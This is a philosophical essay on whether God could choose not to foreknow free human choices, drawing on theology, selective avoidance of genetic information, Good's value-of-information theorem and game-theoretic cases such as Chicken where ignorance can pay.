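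The biblical scholar Gilbert Bilezikian also conflates knowing with interfering. In a passage from *Christianity 101* (1993), reproduced in opentheism.info's *Does God simply choose to limit his knowledge?*, he suggests that God often limits his awareness of what people do, as if he had put them in a "bubble of non-interference". Bilezikian thinks this makes God more sovereign, because he controls even the exercise of his own sovereignty. That may be right, but God could know what Jones was about to do and still not interfere. He would need to limit his knowledge as well only if the knowledge itself would do some harm.

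The Methodist scholar Adam Clarke argued in *Acts 2:47*, a note from his early nineteenth-century Bible commentary, that God is not obliged to know all that he can know. Clarke defined omniscience as the power to know all things, and compared it to God's power to make millions of solar systems, which God does not see fit to use.

The rest of the note is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Clarke says that past, present and future all exist for God in one "eternal Now", and it is hard to see how God could decline to look at what is already in front of him. He also says that God cannot know as certain what he has made contingent, which seems closer to Swinburne's view than to Willard's. He may only have meant the traditional view that God knows what we will do even though we don't have to do it. Clarke quotes a defence of that view from a writer called Bird, who argues that someone who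 sees a man walking while the sun shines sees both things happen, but knows that the sun had to shine and that the man could have stayed where he was. Clarke calls this a good argument, but says he prefers to make God's knowledge free.

The Scottish writer Andrew Michael Ramsay treated God's attention to finite things as a matter of choice in *The Philosophical Principles of Natural and Revealed Religion* (1748). More recently, the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann wrote that God doesn't know everything in advance because he doesn't want to, and that he waits to see how his creatures respond.

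### Past beliefs and past truths

If God declined to look, he had no belief about whether Jones would mow, so Pike's first premise is false. The argument from prior truth is unaffected. Tuggy answers that argument by denying that there was any prior truth about the mowing, but Willard cannot, because God can decline to look only if there is something to find out. Willard's view therefore protects freedom only if an infallible past belief would take away Jones's power to refrain and a past truth would not.

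In *What Does God Know?*, David Hunt (2009) opposes open theism in all its forms, but he gives a good explanation of why the truth of a prediction does not affect the event it predicts. "Caesar was assassinated in 44 B.C." is true now because of what happened in 44 BC, not because of anything happening today. Likewise, if Hunt's wife votes for a certain candidate tomorrow, it is true today that she will, and her vote makes it true. A gambler who bets on heads has made a true prediction if the coin lands heads, even if nothing about the coin had settled the result when he placed the bet, because the toss makes the prediction true.

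Pike's argument needs something that is finished by Saturday and that guarantees Jones will mow. An infallible belief meets both conditions. A friend's forecast on Friday meets only the first, because it can be wrong, and the truth that Jones will mow meets only the second, because it is not an event that took place on Friday.

Abraham thinks this does not rescue the Or HaChaim. He uses Richard Taylor's story about Osmo, a teacher who finds a library book called *The Story of Osmo*. It describes his whole life accurately, including his discovery of the book. Osmo reads in the later pages that he will die in a plane crash, and he does, despite trying to avoid it. Abraham argues that if Osmo had never gone into the library, the book would have been just as accurate about the rest of his life, and he would have been just as doomed. On this view, the existence of the information takes away Osmo's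 freedom, whether or not anyone reads it, so God would not restore human freedom by choosing not to look.

This is convincing about books. A book on a shelf is a finished object, and Taylor stipulates that this one is never wrong, so it has both features that Pike's argument needs. If God already possessed the answer about Jones and never consulted it, Jones would be no better off than Osmo. But a truth that nobody has written down or believed is not such an object, and the story gives no new reason to think that it would bind anyone. One of Abraham's readers, Ariel, objected that the book doesn't cause the crash. Abraham replied, correctly, that the connection is logical and doesn't need a cause, and Pike would agree. The connection must still start from something already fixed, though, and Hunt's examples cast doubt on whether a bare truth about the future is fixed.

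God's ignorance can help Jones, then, only if the answer about Saturday is not stored anywhere on Friday, not even in a part of God's mind that he ignores. To still be able to learn the answer, God would have to be able to see Saturday's mowing directly, and so form a belief on Friday because of something that happens on Saturday. Until he looked, there would be no belief or record to threaten Jones's freedom. This seems consistent, but it requires an effect to come before its cause, which Swinburne argues is impossible. It probably also requires Saturday's mowing to exist already in some sense, so that God can see it. Rhoda argues that if future events existed, God would know them, because a perfect knower is directly acquainted with everything that exists. To decline to look, God would have to be able to shut out part of reality.

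### When looking would change the choice

Suppose God's foreknowledge would take away Jones's freedom. Then no choice can be both free and foreknown by God, but it doesn't follow that God couldn't have looked at what Jones will do. Similarly, nobody can read a letter and leave it unread, but a letter that is in fact unread can still be opened. Perhaps God can look, and Jones will not be free if God does.

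Michael C., whose question prompted the replies at opentheism.info, holds this view. He thinks God can foreknow any future choice if he wants to but often refrains, which leaves the person with libertarian freedom. In his view, a choice God does foreknow is free only in the weaker sense that the person does as they wish.

A defender of this view needs to explain how God's looking would deprive Jones of the power to refrain. Perhaps God could look only by putting causes in place that settle what Jones does. But then God would be controlling Jones, and wouldn't learn what Jones would have done if left alone. If God declines to look in this way, he is simply making the future unknowable.

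In his reply to Michael C., Hasker considers whether God could settle some choices in the actual world, and so foreknow them, while leaving others open. Hasker sees two problems with this. First, if God settled choices often, he would defeat his own purpose in giving people free will. Second, the circumstances of a settled choice usually depend on earlier free choices.

For example, God might arrange on Monday that Jones will mow on Saturday if the grass is long and he has a mower. God still can't know on Monday that Jones will mow if a neighbour might borrow the mower on Thursday and not return it. He could settle the neighbour's choice as well, but that choice depends on other people in turn. To be certain that Jones will mow, God might have to take away the freedom of many of his neighbours. The example shows that God could not look at one choice and leave the others undisturbed, as Michael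 C. seems to imagine he could. It doesn't show that selective foreknowledge is impossible, since God can always override the circumstances.

Abraham, in *The Question of Foreknowledge and Free Will 3 (Column 302)*, eventually reads the Or HaChaim in a similar way. He now proposes, as the most charitable interpretation, that God prevents the information from existing rather than looking away from it. God does this simply by giving people free choice, because the information comes into existence only when they choose. When a reader asked in 2025 where the withheld knowledge was supposed to be, since Osmo's book at least exists on its own, Abraham answered that the knowledge isn't anywhere.

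The new interpretation makes ibn Attar's position consistent, but it is doubtful that he held this view. In Abraham's own translation, ibn Attar says that the knowledge God withholds nevertheless "exists in itself". The interpretation also does not explain his account of the flood. If sins were unknown only because nobody had committed them yet, God would have learned of each one as it happened and would not have needed to choose, generations later, to look at them.

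### When looking would leave the choice alone

The other possibility is that God's looking would change nothing about how Jones comes to mow. Jones would weigh the same reasons and make the same undetermined decision, and God would see it early. If Pike is right, Jones would still lack the power to refrain, because God would already have believed that he would mow. In this version, God could find out how Jones will decide, but he refrains from looking because his belief alone would make the decision unavoidable. This is the only version in which declining to look helps preserve Jones's freedom and also differs from making the future unknowable.

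Hunt finds it incredible that a mere belief could have this effect. He asks us to imagine an action that meets our favourite criteria for freedom as fully as possible, and then to add someone who infallibly foresees it. If we learned that the agent was hypnotised, or that invisible wires were moving his limbs, we would have good reason to stop calling the action free, but learning that someone foresaw it gives us no such reason. Hunt admits that this doesn't identify the mistake in Pike's argument. He compares our position to hearing Zeno's proof that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise. We have seen faster things pass slower ones, so we know the proof is wrong even if we can't say where.

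Pike's defenders need not accept this comparison, because we can watch a runner overtake a tortoise, but nobody has watched a person freely do what an infallible being foreknew. If the power to do otherwise is among our criteria for freedom, and Pike is right, then free action and infallible foreknowledge are incompatible, and Hunt's experiment combines them. We would only think we had imagined it, as we might think we had imagined a barber who shaves all and only the men who don't shave themselves.

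Even so, Hunt's experiment is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that God protects our freedom by not looking. They must accept that the same decision, made in the same way and for the same reasons, would be free if God looked away but not if he looked. And if Jones had decided to refrain, God would have seen that instead, so in an obvious sense God's belief depends on Jones's decision and does not dictate it. Todd attributes the conflict to earlier causes, but those would operate whether or not God looked. The proposal works only if God's belief removes freedom by itself, which is the part of Pike's argument that people find hardest to believe.

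If God's foreknowledge would not take away Jones's freedom, God can look without harming him. God might still have another reason not to look, and Ibn Attar's argument about the wicked can be read as giving one. In the text at hebrewbible.app, it is the wicked who believe that foreknowing an event makes it happen. God could disagree with them and still want to take away their excuse. But if the excuse is bad, he could simply reject it.

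Sanders suggests another benefit of ignorance, which is that it would make God's conditional promises sincere. He argues that such promises, like the one to King Saul, can't be sincere if God already knows the condition won't be met. Hunt replies that God can truthfully tell a nation he will spare it if it repents, even if he knows it won't. The promise gives people a reason to repent. If God also told them they would be destroyed, they might reason that repentance was useless, so he wisely keeps this to himself. On Hunt's account, God can get what he wants from his promise by keeping quiet about what he knows. Ignorance would add something only if it is insincere to make an offer you know the other person will refuse, and people make such offers fairly often, for instance when they invite a relative who never comes.

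Hunt mentions a further argument, about God's freedom rather than ours. Nobody can deliberate about what he already knows will happen, so a God who knew the whole future would have nothing left to decide. If this is right, God has a reason not to look at his own future acts, or perhaps at anything from which he could work them out. The argument gives him no reason to worry about how his knowledge affects Jones.

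Sanders's reply to Michael C. is friendlier than Hasker's. He objects to the view in Jon Tal Murphree's *Divine Paradoxes* (1998) that a timeless God has complete foreknowledge but can choose to keep some of it out of his consciousness so that he can respond to people. Sanders complains that Murphree doesn't explain how God could choose not to know something, or how a timeless being could respond to anyone. He has no such complaint about a God who never acquires the knowledge. Guidance, prayer and sin would work in much the same way for that God as for the God of open theism, so Sanders would count people who believe in him as open theists who disagree with the others only about why God doesn't know what we will do.

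This is true of everyday religious life, where all that matters is whether God knows, but less true of what God could have done. On Willard's view, but not Hasker's, God could have found out about any crime before it happened.

### Unused power and unused knowledge

A God who declined to look would not be omniscient in the ordinary sense, as Hunt readily acknowledges. But Hunt also gives the best defence of such a God, which is that nobody thinks God less powerful for not using all his power. God could fill the sky with elephants, and he is still omnipotent though he hasn't done so. So perhaps he also loses nothing by not knowing everything he could know. Clarke and Willard go further and still call such a God "omniscient", by which they mean that he has the power to know.

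Rhoda's principle is that a God with the greatest possible knowledge knows whatever he could know. This rules out the defence, because a God who could look at the future and didn't would lack knowledge he could have had, however great his ability to know.

The seventeenth-century Puritan Stephen Charnock also compared knowledge with power, but reached the opposite conclusion from Clarke's. He wrote that God would not be omniscient if there were anything he could know but didn't, just as he would not be almighty if some possible thing were beyond his power. Charnock compares a truth that God doesn't know with a deed that God can't do, while Clarke compares it with one that God can do but doesn't. Each comparison is correct if one accepts the definition of omniscience behind it, so neither can show which definition is right.

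The ordinary meaning of the words supports Charnock. Power is an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them, as a weightlifter is still strong when he is asleep. Knowledge is what someone has after using an ability to find out. A woman who has a ticket to an excellent library but has never opened a book could become learned, but she isn't learned yet. God would certainly have an ability to find things out, even if he left it unused as he does some of his power. But if this ability were enough for omniscience, a God who had never looked at anything would be omniscient while knowing nothing.

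Power and knowledge also differ in what happens when God does nothing. If he doesn't use his power to create elephants, there are no elephants. People are likewise ignorant by default and have to make an effort to learn. But God's knowledge is not usually thought to take any effort. If he is directly acquainted with everything that exists, as Rhoda believes, he would have to do something not to know. In Abraham's translation, Ibn Attar denies that God needs to direct his attention to things to know them, and says that only a being who did could become ignorant just by not attending. That is why he thought God's ability to withhold knowledge from himself was beyond human understanding. Willard and Clarke make it sound as if God would only have to refrain from acting.

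None of this shows that a God who declined to look would be less great. It may be better to admit that he is not omniscient and argue that he is no worse for it. Hunt (2009) also resists this view in *The Providential Advantage of Divine Foreknowledge*, saying that full foreknowledge would make God smarter and that this is a strong reason to attribute it to a perfect being, even if he could do nothing with it. But "smarter" seems the wrong word. We call people smart for how well they can work things out, and someone who leaves a friend's diary closed knows less about the friend than someone who reads it, but is no less intelligent.

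Rhoda's principle is also less secure than it looks. He defines God as having the best set of great-making properties that can go together, including power, knowledge and goodness. Nagasawa's view allows that this set might leave out a piece of knowledge that would make God less good. To use this against Rhoda, one would need an example of something God could know but that would be bad for him to know. Jones's freedom, the obvious candidate, is a poor example. If God would have to control Jones to know what he will do, there is no free choice to know about. If God could simply see what Jones will do, it is hard to believe that seeing it would make Jones less free. A better example would have to involve some other good, such as sincerity or God's own ability to deliberate.

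## Marking out what to leave unknown

An agent that wants to stay ignorant has to decide what to stay ignorant of, which seems to require knowing a thing in order to avoid knowing it. The Methodist theologian Richard Watson raised this objection in *Theological Institutes* in the 1820s, against Ramsay's idea that God chooses which finite things to think about. Watson argued that if God refuses to know some class of events, he must have a reason based on what those events are like. God would therefore have to know something about them already, which Watson thought made the idea "somewhat contradictory".

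### Refusing a question and refusing an answer

Richard Watson is right that the agent has to know something, but it need not know the thing it wants to avoid. Suppose a hospital has offered Ana a job, and she has until Friday to decide. An agent can know all this, and know why it would rather not learn her decision, without knowing what she will decide. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (2025) describes a similar case. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the results left out one gene, APOE, because of its link with Alzheimer's disease. He could specify the gene he didn't want to hear about without knowing which version of it he had.

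James Watson did not want the answer to a question, whatever it was, so he refused the question. Refusing only certain answers is much harder. Anyone can obey "Don't find out what Ana decides" without knowing her decision, but they would have to know it first to obey "Don't find out what Ana decides if it is bad news". Richard Watson's objection therefore succeeds against any rule that excludes whatever is bad news. An agent can still refuse the question "Has anything bad happened?", provided it refuses to learn the answer whether it is "yes" or "no".

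People sometimes get round this by having someone else do the sorting, but they can then learn from what they are not told. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition, has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene for it. Some people at risk want to have children without the gene but don't want to know whether they carry it themselves. A clinic can test their embryos and transfer only unaffected ones without telling them what it found. *Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis of Neurodegenerative Diseases* mentions that if there are no embryos to transfer, the parents may guess why. Guido de Wert, an ethicist at Maastricht University, points out that if a clinic tells non-carriers the good news, it indirectly tells everyone else that they are carriers. To prevent this, it might have to repeat the treatment for people who don't need it, or stage sham transfers.

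The exclusion test avoids the problem because the clinic never needs to know whether the parent has the gene. The clinic finds out which grandparent each embryo's copy of the relevant stretch of DNA came from, and discards every embryo whose copy came from the affected grandparent. If the parent does not have the gene, all the discarded embryos were free of the disease, and de Wert lists this loss among the possible objections. Such a loss is typical of choosing not to know, because one gives up the good news along with the bad. *The right not to know and preimplantation genetic diagnosis for Huntington's disease* defends the test against a decision by the Dutch government to disallow it.

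Ibn Attar's two reasons for God's ignorance of sins also differ in whether they select by answer or by question. The first, that God does not dwell on evil, selects by answer, since God would have to know which deeds were evil to exclude them. The second, that God leaves choices free, selects by question, since an honest choice needs to be as free as a wicked one. But in the commentary at hebrewbible.app, God foresees the deeds of the righteous and excludes only sins, so the exclusion works by answer even when its purpose is freedom. Suppose God knows on Thursday that Ana will find a wallet on Friday. If he would have foreseen her returning it, he can infer from not foreseeing this that she will keep it. Some good deeds would also reveal the sins that led to them. Noah built the ark because God had decided to destroy a corrupt generation, so a God who foresaw Noah's obedience could have guessed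 much about that generation's sins.

Refusing a question can also reveal something. If God decides not to know whether Ana will take the hospital's job, he already knows that someone at the hospital will choose to offer it. He could avoid this by following a general rule, such as never looking at a free choice or at anything that depends on one. But then he could not look at Ana's desk on Monday, because whether she was there would show whether she had taken the job. A God who kept strictly to this rule would know about future eclipses but very little about future human history, and would be almost as ignorant as the God of open theism.

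### What the remaining evidence gives away

James Watson published his genome in 2008 without the APOE gene. According to *The development of large-scale de-identified biomedical databases in the age of genomics*, others later used a statistical model to infer the missing gene with a high degree of confidence. This was possible because stretches of DNA that lie close together are usually inherited together. Watson had managed to choose which question to leave unanswered without learning the answer, but the DNA he published was enough for others to work it out.

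An agent that knows everything about the present would face this problem with almost any question about people. Suppose that, before considering any evidence, the agent thinks Ana is 50 per cent likely to take the job. It then notices that she has asked about schools near the hospital, stopped applying elsewhere and complained about her present job, and that her lease is about to end. Suppose each of these four cues is three times as likely to appear if she is going to accept as if she is going to refuse, and that once we know what she will do, none of them makes any other more or less likely. Each cue then multiplies the odds by three, so the four together take them from 1 to 1 to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1. The probability that she accepts is 81 out of 82, or 98.8 per cent.

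| Cues the agent uses | Odds that Ana accepts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Leaving out one of the four cues makes almost no difference, and even an agent that keeps only one is right 75% of the time. To know no more about Ana's decision than it did at the start, the agent would have to give up all four cues.

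Real cues usually overlap. If Ana would only have asked about schools because her lease was ending, the two cues together predict no more than one does. The agent's forecast is then weaker than it would be with two independent cues, but leaving out the question about schools doesn't weaken it further. James Watson's gene was a case of this kind, since the neighbouring DNA carried much the same information as the gene.

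The agent can know that a fact bears on Ana's decision without knowing what the fact is, so having to know which facts matter does not revive Richard Watson's objection. Suppose the agent thinks Ana is 50 per cent likely to accept. Suppose also that there is a three in four chance that her lease is ending if she will accept, and a one in four chance if she will refuse. Checking the lease would move the agent's forecast to either 75 or 25 per cent, with equal probability. Until it checks, its forecast stays at the average of the two, which is 50 per cent. So the agent can work out that it should avoid the lease without learning anything about what Ana will decide. It could not drop cues one by one until its forecast looked suitably uncertain, because it would have to read the cues to see their effect.

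This helps an agent that has not yet looked at the evidence. But if, as Rhoda believes, God is directly acquainted with everything that exists, he already knows about the lease and the schools. He would have to either refrain from drawing conclusions from them or accept having a very good forecast.

### The Shelah's forecasting God

Isaiah Horowitz, a rabbi of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries known as the Shelah, described a God who has such forecasts. In passages that Michael Abraham quotes, Horowitz borrows a distinction from the law of inheritance. A firstborn son receives a double share of what his father already possessed, but not of what was still due to come to the father. Likewise, God knows beforehand what is due to happen, but what will actually happen is not settled until people choose. After the binding of Isaac, God tells the patriarch Abraham that he now knows Abraham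 fears him. Horowitz takes this to mean that what God had expected was now settled.

Horowitz says that people's choices have changed many thousands of things that were due to happen. Many others, he says, have turned out as expected, even though the people involved could have acted differently. His example is the Talmudic sage Samuel, who was due to be called wise but never rabbi. This came true, but Samuel could have chosen not to study at all.

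Michael Abraham compares this God to an "ultimate psychologist", who knows the present state of every human soul perfectly and can tell exactly where it is heading. If someone does the unexpected, God was not mistaken, because he believed only that the person was tending towards something else. If God thinks Ana is 98.8 per cent likely to accept, her refusal doesn't make his estimate wrong. It would be wrong if, among many people in her position, far more than one in 82 refused.

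On Horowitz's account, prophets also foretell only what is due to happen. Richard Watson thought that without certain foreknowledge of free acts, prophecy would be mere "guess and conjecture". He noted that the biblical predictions of the fall of Babylon and Jerusalem depended on innumerable choices by kings, generals and soldiers. This is a serious difficulty for Horowitz, because even excellent forecasts of single choices combine into a poor forecast of a long series. If an event needs a hundred independent choices to go as expected, and each is 98.8 per cent likely to do so, the chance that they all will is about 30 per cent. Some events don't need every choice to go a particular way, and a weak city with strong enemies may well fall whatever its guards do. But the Babylon prophecy Watson cited included a night of feasting and gates left open, which are much harder to forecast from the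 state of people's souls.

Horowitz's view also makes it difficult to test a prophet, since a true prophet's predictions could fail. Abraham answers that in such cases God temporarily removes people's freedom so that the prediction is certain to come true. The same answer would work for Babylon, but a great many people would then have been unfree on the night the city fell.

### How much ignorance is enough

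Horowitz's God gives up certainty and keeps his forecasts. Whether that is enough depends on why he wanted to be ignorant.

If the purpose is to leave Ana free, God doesn't need to ignore any of the cues. A forecast of 98.8 per cent can be wrong, and Pike's argument concerns only beliefs that cannot be wrong. The inference problem therefore doesn't arise for people who want God to be ignorant only for the sake of libertarian freedom.

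Forecasts are also compatible with ibn Attar's aim of leaving the wicked without an excuse, since a forecast that can be wrong doesn't compel anyone. A thief could still complain that God had every reason to expect the theft and let it happen, but that complaint is about God's failure to intervene and doesn't show that the thief couldn't have refrained.

It is less clear that ignorance would make God's promises sincere, as Sanders wanted. If God is only 98.8 per cent sure that King Saul will fail to meet a condition, Saul might still earn the reward. But it would be strange if that small doubt made an otherwise insincere promise entirely sincere. Most of what is wrong with making an offer one knows will fail seems to remain when one is almost sure it will. Moltmann's God, who waits to see how his creatures will respond, would also have little to wait for if he were right about them 81 times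 in 82.

An agent that wants to avoid steering people should not be even 75 per cent sure how they would respond to it. Suppose a recruiter knows that half of the candidates like Ana accept when he writes to them, and three quarters accept when he telephones them at home. If he telephones, he can expect to hire 25 more out of every hundred, though he is never sure of any one of them. To avoid using such knowledge, he has to leave unknown both what Ana will do and what she would do if he approached her in various ways, including ways he never tries.

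### Having the evidence without drawing the conclusion

Perhaps an agent could keep all four cues about Ana and never put them together. An example in Hunt's *Dispositional Omniscience* (1995) helps to show what this would achieve. John would say that 7 + 4 = 11 if he thought about it. If he remembers the sum, we say he believed it all along, even while thinking about something else. If he needs a calculator, we say he didn't believe it until he looked. If he works it out, the case lies somewhere in between.

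Philosophers disagree about this middle case. Hunt reports that Daniel Dennett counts what a person could infer as something the person believes, while Alvin Goldman does not. Joseph Margolis holds that the person knows it without believing it. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for people who are between believing something and failing to believe it. This seems to describe someone who has noticed all of Ana's cues but has not yet thought about what they mean.

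Whether someone already knows a conclusion depends partly on how hard it is to reach. A student who has learned the axioms of geometry does not yet know every theorem that follows from them, because most would take him years to prove. A mind that needed no time or effort would have every theorem as readily available as we have our own telephone numbers. Hunt says that God would know whether something was true just by considering it. A conclusion God hasn't drawn would then be very like a memory he isn't thinking about. Hunt also doubts that there is a sharp line between remembering and looking things up. He imagines a memory device that people strap to their heads, sold with a dictionary of quotations already loaded, and asks whether its owner would be remembering the quotations or looking them up.

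Whether God draws the conclusion makes no difference to Ana's freedom. Hunt argues that a belief stored in God's mind is as much a part of the fixed past as a conscious one, so God's not bringing it to mind would help Ana no more than leaving the book unread would help Osmo. A mere ability to find out is different, because what God would have believed if he had looked depends on what Ana goes on to do.

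If the evidence guaranteed Ana's choice, she could not choose otherwise, even if nobody ever reasoned from it. She can still refuse if the evidence does not guarantee her choice, even after God has drawn every conclusion from it.

Drawing the conclusion does matter if God wants to be able to make decisions of his own. Hunt points out that if foreknowing one's own acts rules out deliberating about them, it can do so only while one has the knowledge in mind. Someone who has heard that Sunday's concert is cancelled, but has forgotten, can still deliberate about going. Forgetting is a lapse, but Hunt thinks an agent could also disregard a belief deliberately and for a good reason, and that this would not be a defect.

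Hunt suggests how God might use foreknowledge while still making decisions. God would begin with conditional plans, such as "If Ana takes the job, I will help her settle in." He would then look ahead to see which of the conditions will come true, without looking at his own future actions. If he saw that Ana will take the job, he could infer that he will help her, and drawing this conclusion would itself be his decision. Hunt admits that the scheme does not help preserve human freedom, because the conditions include what people will do.

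An agent that wants to avoid steering Ana gains very little by not drawing the conclusion. Many philosophers, including Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle, have thought that believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true. Hunt sets this view aside for his own purposes, but he mentions a proposal by A. A. Howsepian that shows why it matters here. Howsepian argues that God might lack foreknowledge of free actions and yet act exactly as he would if he had it, which would give him all the practical advantages of knowing what people were going to do. Similarly, a recruiter might telephone Ana at home because of what he has noticed about her, without ever thinking that she is more likely to say yes that way, and she would be no harder to persuade.

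## Whether a rational agent could have a reason to refuse free knowledge

Suppose Ana takes the hospital job, and an agent responsible for the patients could find out, without giving anything up, whether she will make a serious mistake in her first month. The agent could always ignore the forecast, so it is hard to see how having it could leave the agent worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem based on this idea in 1967. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should refuse the forecast has to find an assumption of the theorem that fails in Ana's case.

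### Good's theorem

Suppose Ana has a 0.3 chance of making the mistake. The mistake costs 50 if nobody is checking her work. Having a colleague check everything for a month costs 10 and removes the risk. Without a forecast, the agent can pay the 10 or accept an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it pays the 10. With a perfect forecast, it pays for checking only if Ana is going to fail, and its expected cost is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The forecast is therefore worth 7. If being forecast harms Ana, and the agent counts that harm among its costs, it should refuse the forecast only if the harm comes to more than 7. (If every cost were ten times higher, the harm would have to exceed 70.)

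A less accurate forecast is worth less. Suppose it is right nine times in ten, whether or not Ana is going to fail. It will predict failure 34 per cent of the time, and each time the agent will pay 10 to check. It will also miss a real failure 3 per cent of the time, at a cost of 50. The expected cost is 3.4 + 1.5 = 4.9, so this forecast is worth 10 − 4.9 = 5.1. Checking is worth its cost whenever Ana's chance of failing is above 20 per cent, so a forecast that could only move that chance from 30 per cent to 25 or 40 would be worth nothing, because the agent would check either way.

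Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short version of Good's proof. The agent has several acts to choose from and can first run a free experiment with several possible results. Pr(*e*) is the probability of result *e*, and EU(*A* | *e*) is the expected utility of act *A* given that result.

- If the agent decides now, it has to pick one act for all the results. The value of doing so is the maximum, over all acts *A*, of Σ Pr(*e*) × EU(*A* | *e*).
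- If it decides after the experiment, it can pick a different act for each result. The value of doing so is Σ Pr(*e*) × (the maximum of EU(*A* | *e*) over all acts *A*).

The two formulas differ only in whether the agent takes the maximum before or after averaging. Choosing the best act for each result does at least as well on average as any single act, so the second value is never smaller than the first. It is larger if some possible result would make the agent regret the act it would have picked in advance. In Ana's case, with costs written as negative utilities, the first value is −10, the larger of −10 and −15, and the second is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3.

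Others had argued this way before Good. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds without a new observation, when an agent is merely going to think about a subject and may have an insight, as long as it trusts the opinions it will end up with. Trusting them means that it would adopt a later opinion now if it knew what that opinion would be. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that has noticed all the cues about Ana and is deciding whether to put them together. An AI that maximises expected utility would have the same reason to forecast people, unless its design gave it some reason not to.

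### Errors in using the knowledge

The proof assumes that the agent will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who understands the result perfectly and then picks the worst act. Both would do better without the experiment. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent can have good reasons to be uncertain about how it will update its beliefs, and that this uncertainty can make it irrational to accept even free and relevant information.

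The proof also assumes that the agent has a definite probability for everything. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and you can't put even a rough probability on whether Ana has a secret. You then learn that the coin landed heads if and only if she has one. Before, you could give heads a probability of 50 per cent, but now you can't put a probability on it either. Grünwald and Halpern represent this kind of uncertainty by a set of probabilities. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, they argue that people who have it are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they are trying to predict. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld reached a similar conclusion in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

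These are reasons for a limited agent to be careful. They might apply to a superintelligence, but they don't apply to a God who never misreads evidence and who, as Peacocke believed, knows the exact chance of every possible future.

### When others react to what one knows

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof fails even for an agent who reasons perfectly, unless two further conditions hold. Roughly, looking must not affect what there is to see, and each act must be as good after looking as it would have been otherwise. The first condition often fails when the fact is what another person will do, because that person may act differently towards someone who can foresee what they will do.

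In *Superior Beings*, the political scientist Steven Brams (2007) uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from us. One of his examples is the game of Chicken, in which Smith and Jones drive straight at each other and each most wants to keep going while the other swerves. The table lists Smith's payoff first.

| | Jones swerves | Jones goes straight |
|---|---|---|
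| **Smith swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Smith goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Smith can foresee what Jones will do, and Jones knows it. If Jones swerves, Smith will go straight and Jones will get 2. If Jones goes straight, Smith will foresee it and swerve, because swerving gets him 2 and going straight would get him only 1. Jones will then get 4, so he goes straight. Smith does worse than Jones because Jones knows that Smith can foresee his choice. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

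If neither player can foresee the other's choice, they may both decide at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* calls this a mixed strategy. Against a Jones who swerves half the time, Smith gets an average of 2.5 from swerving (half of 3 + 2) and 2.5 from going straight (half of 4 + 1). He has no reason to prefer either, and if he also swerves half the time, neither has Jones. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Smith averages 2.5 in it, which is better than the 2 he gets as a known predictor, though the two of them crash one time in four. (Brams's numbers only rank the outcomes, so the averages mean something only if we treat them as amounts.)

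Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one player always swerves and the other always goes straight. If Jones has a reputation for never swerving, Smith will get 2 whether or not he can predict anything. Ignorance gives Smith only a chance of doing better than 2.

Smith's ignorance is also useless unless Jones believes it is real, and Jones has good reason to be suspicious. If Jones swerves half the time because he thinks Smith can't predict him, but Smith secretly can, Smith gets 4 when Jones swerves and 2 when Jones doesn't.

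| Can Smith predict Jones? | Does Jones think he can? | Smith's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | 2.5 on average |
| Yes | No | 3 on average |
| No | Yes | 2 if he swerves, 1 if he goes straight |

Smith would most like to know what Jones will do and have Jones think that Smith doesn't know. The worst position for Smith is to give up the knowledge and have Jones not believe it, because Jones will go straight and Smith won't know that in advance.

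Being a known predictor is a handicap in Chicken because Jones benefits from having his choice foreseen. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can foresee the other's choice wins every time, even if the other player knows about this ability. In his chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams considers all 78 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes strictly. Only Chicken and five others are vulnerable to the paradox. In two more, the ordinary player can secure a higher-ranked outcome than the omniscient player does, but not his best one.

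People can also react to a forecaster without making the forecast harmful. If Ana knows that the agent will foresee her mistakes and arrange for someone to catch them, she may take less care. If her chance of failing doubles to 0.6, the agent's expected cost rises from 3 to 6, and the forecast's value falls from 7 to 4. Its value can't be negative in this example, because the agent never pays more than the 10 it would have paid without a forecast.

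Brams thinks that an omniscient player can escape the paradox if the rules let both players keep taking turns after their first choices. Suppose Jones has gone straight and Smith has swerved. Smith can switch to going straight, which would leave them with 1 each. Jones would then do best to back down and take 2, which would give Smith 4. Jones can foresee this, so he has a reason to swerve before Smith switches and settle for 3 each. This might happen in a strike or a trade dispute, where both sides can spend a while in the worst outcome and then leave it, but drivers who have crashed can't undo the crash. Brams also found games in which the extra moves don't help. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against him that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, like the original Chicken, where each side chooses once.

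Ignorance can have strategic value in business too. *The value of ignorance* studies a model in which someone can privately gather information before signing a contract. The model has no equilibrium in which that person is perfectly informed, even if the information is free, because being poorly informed has strategic benefits.

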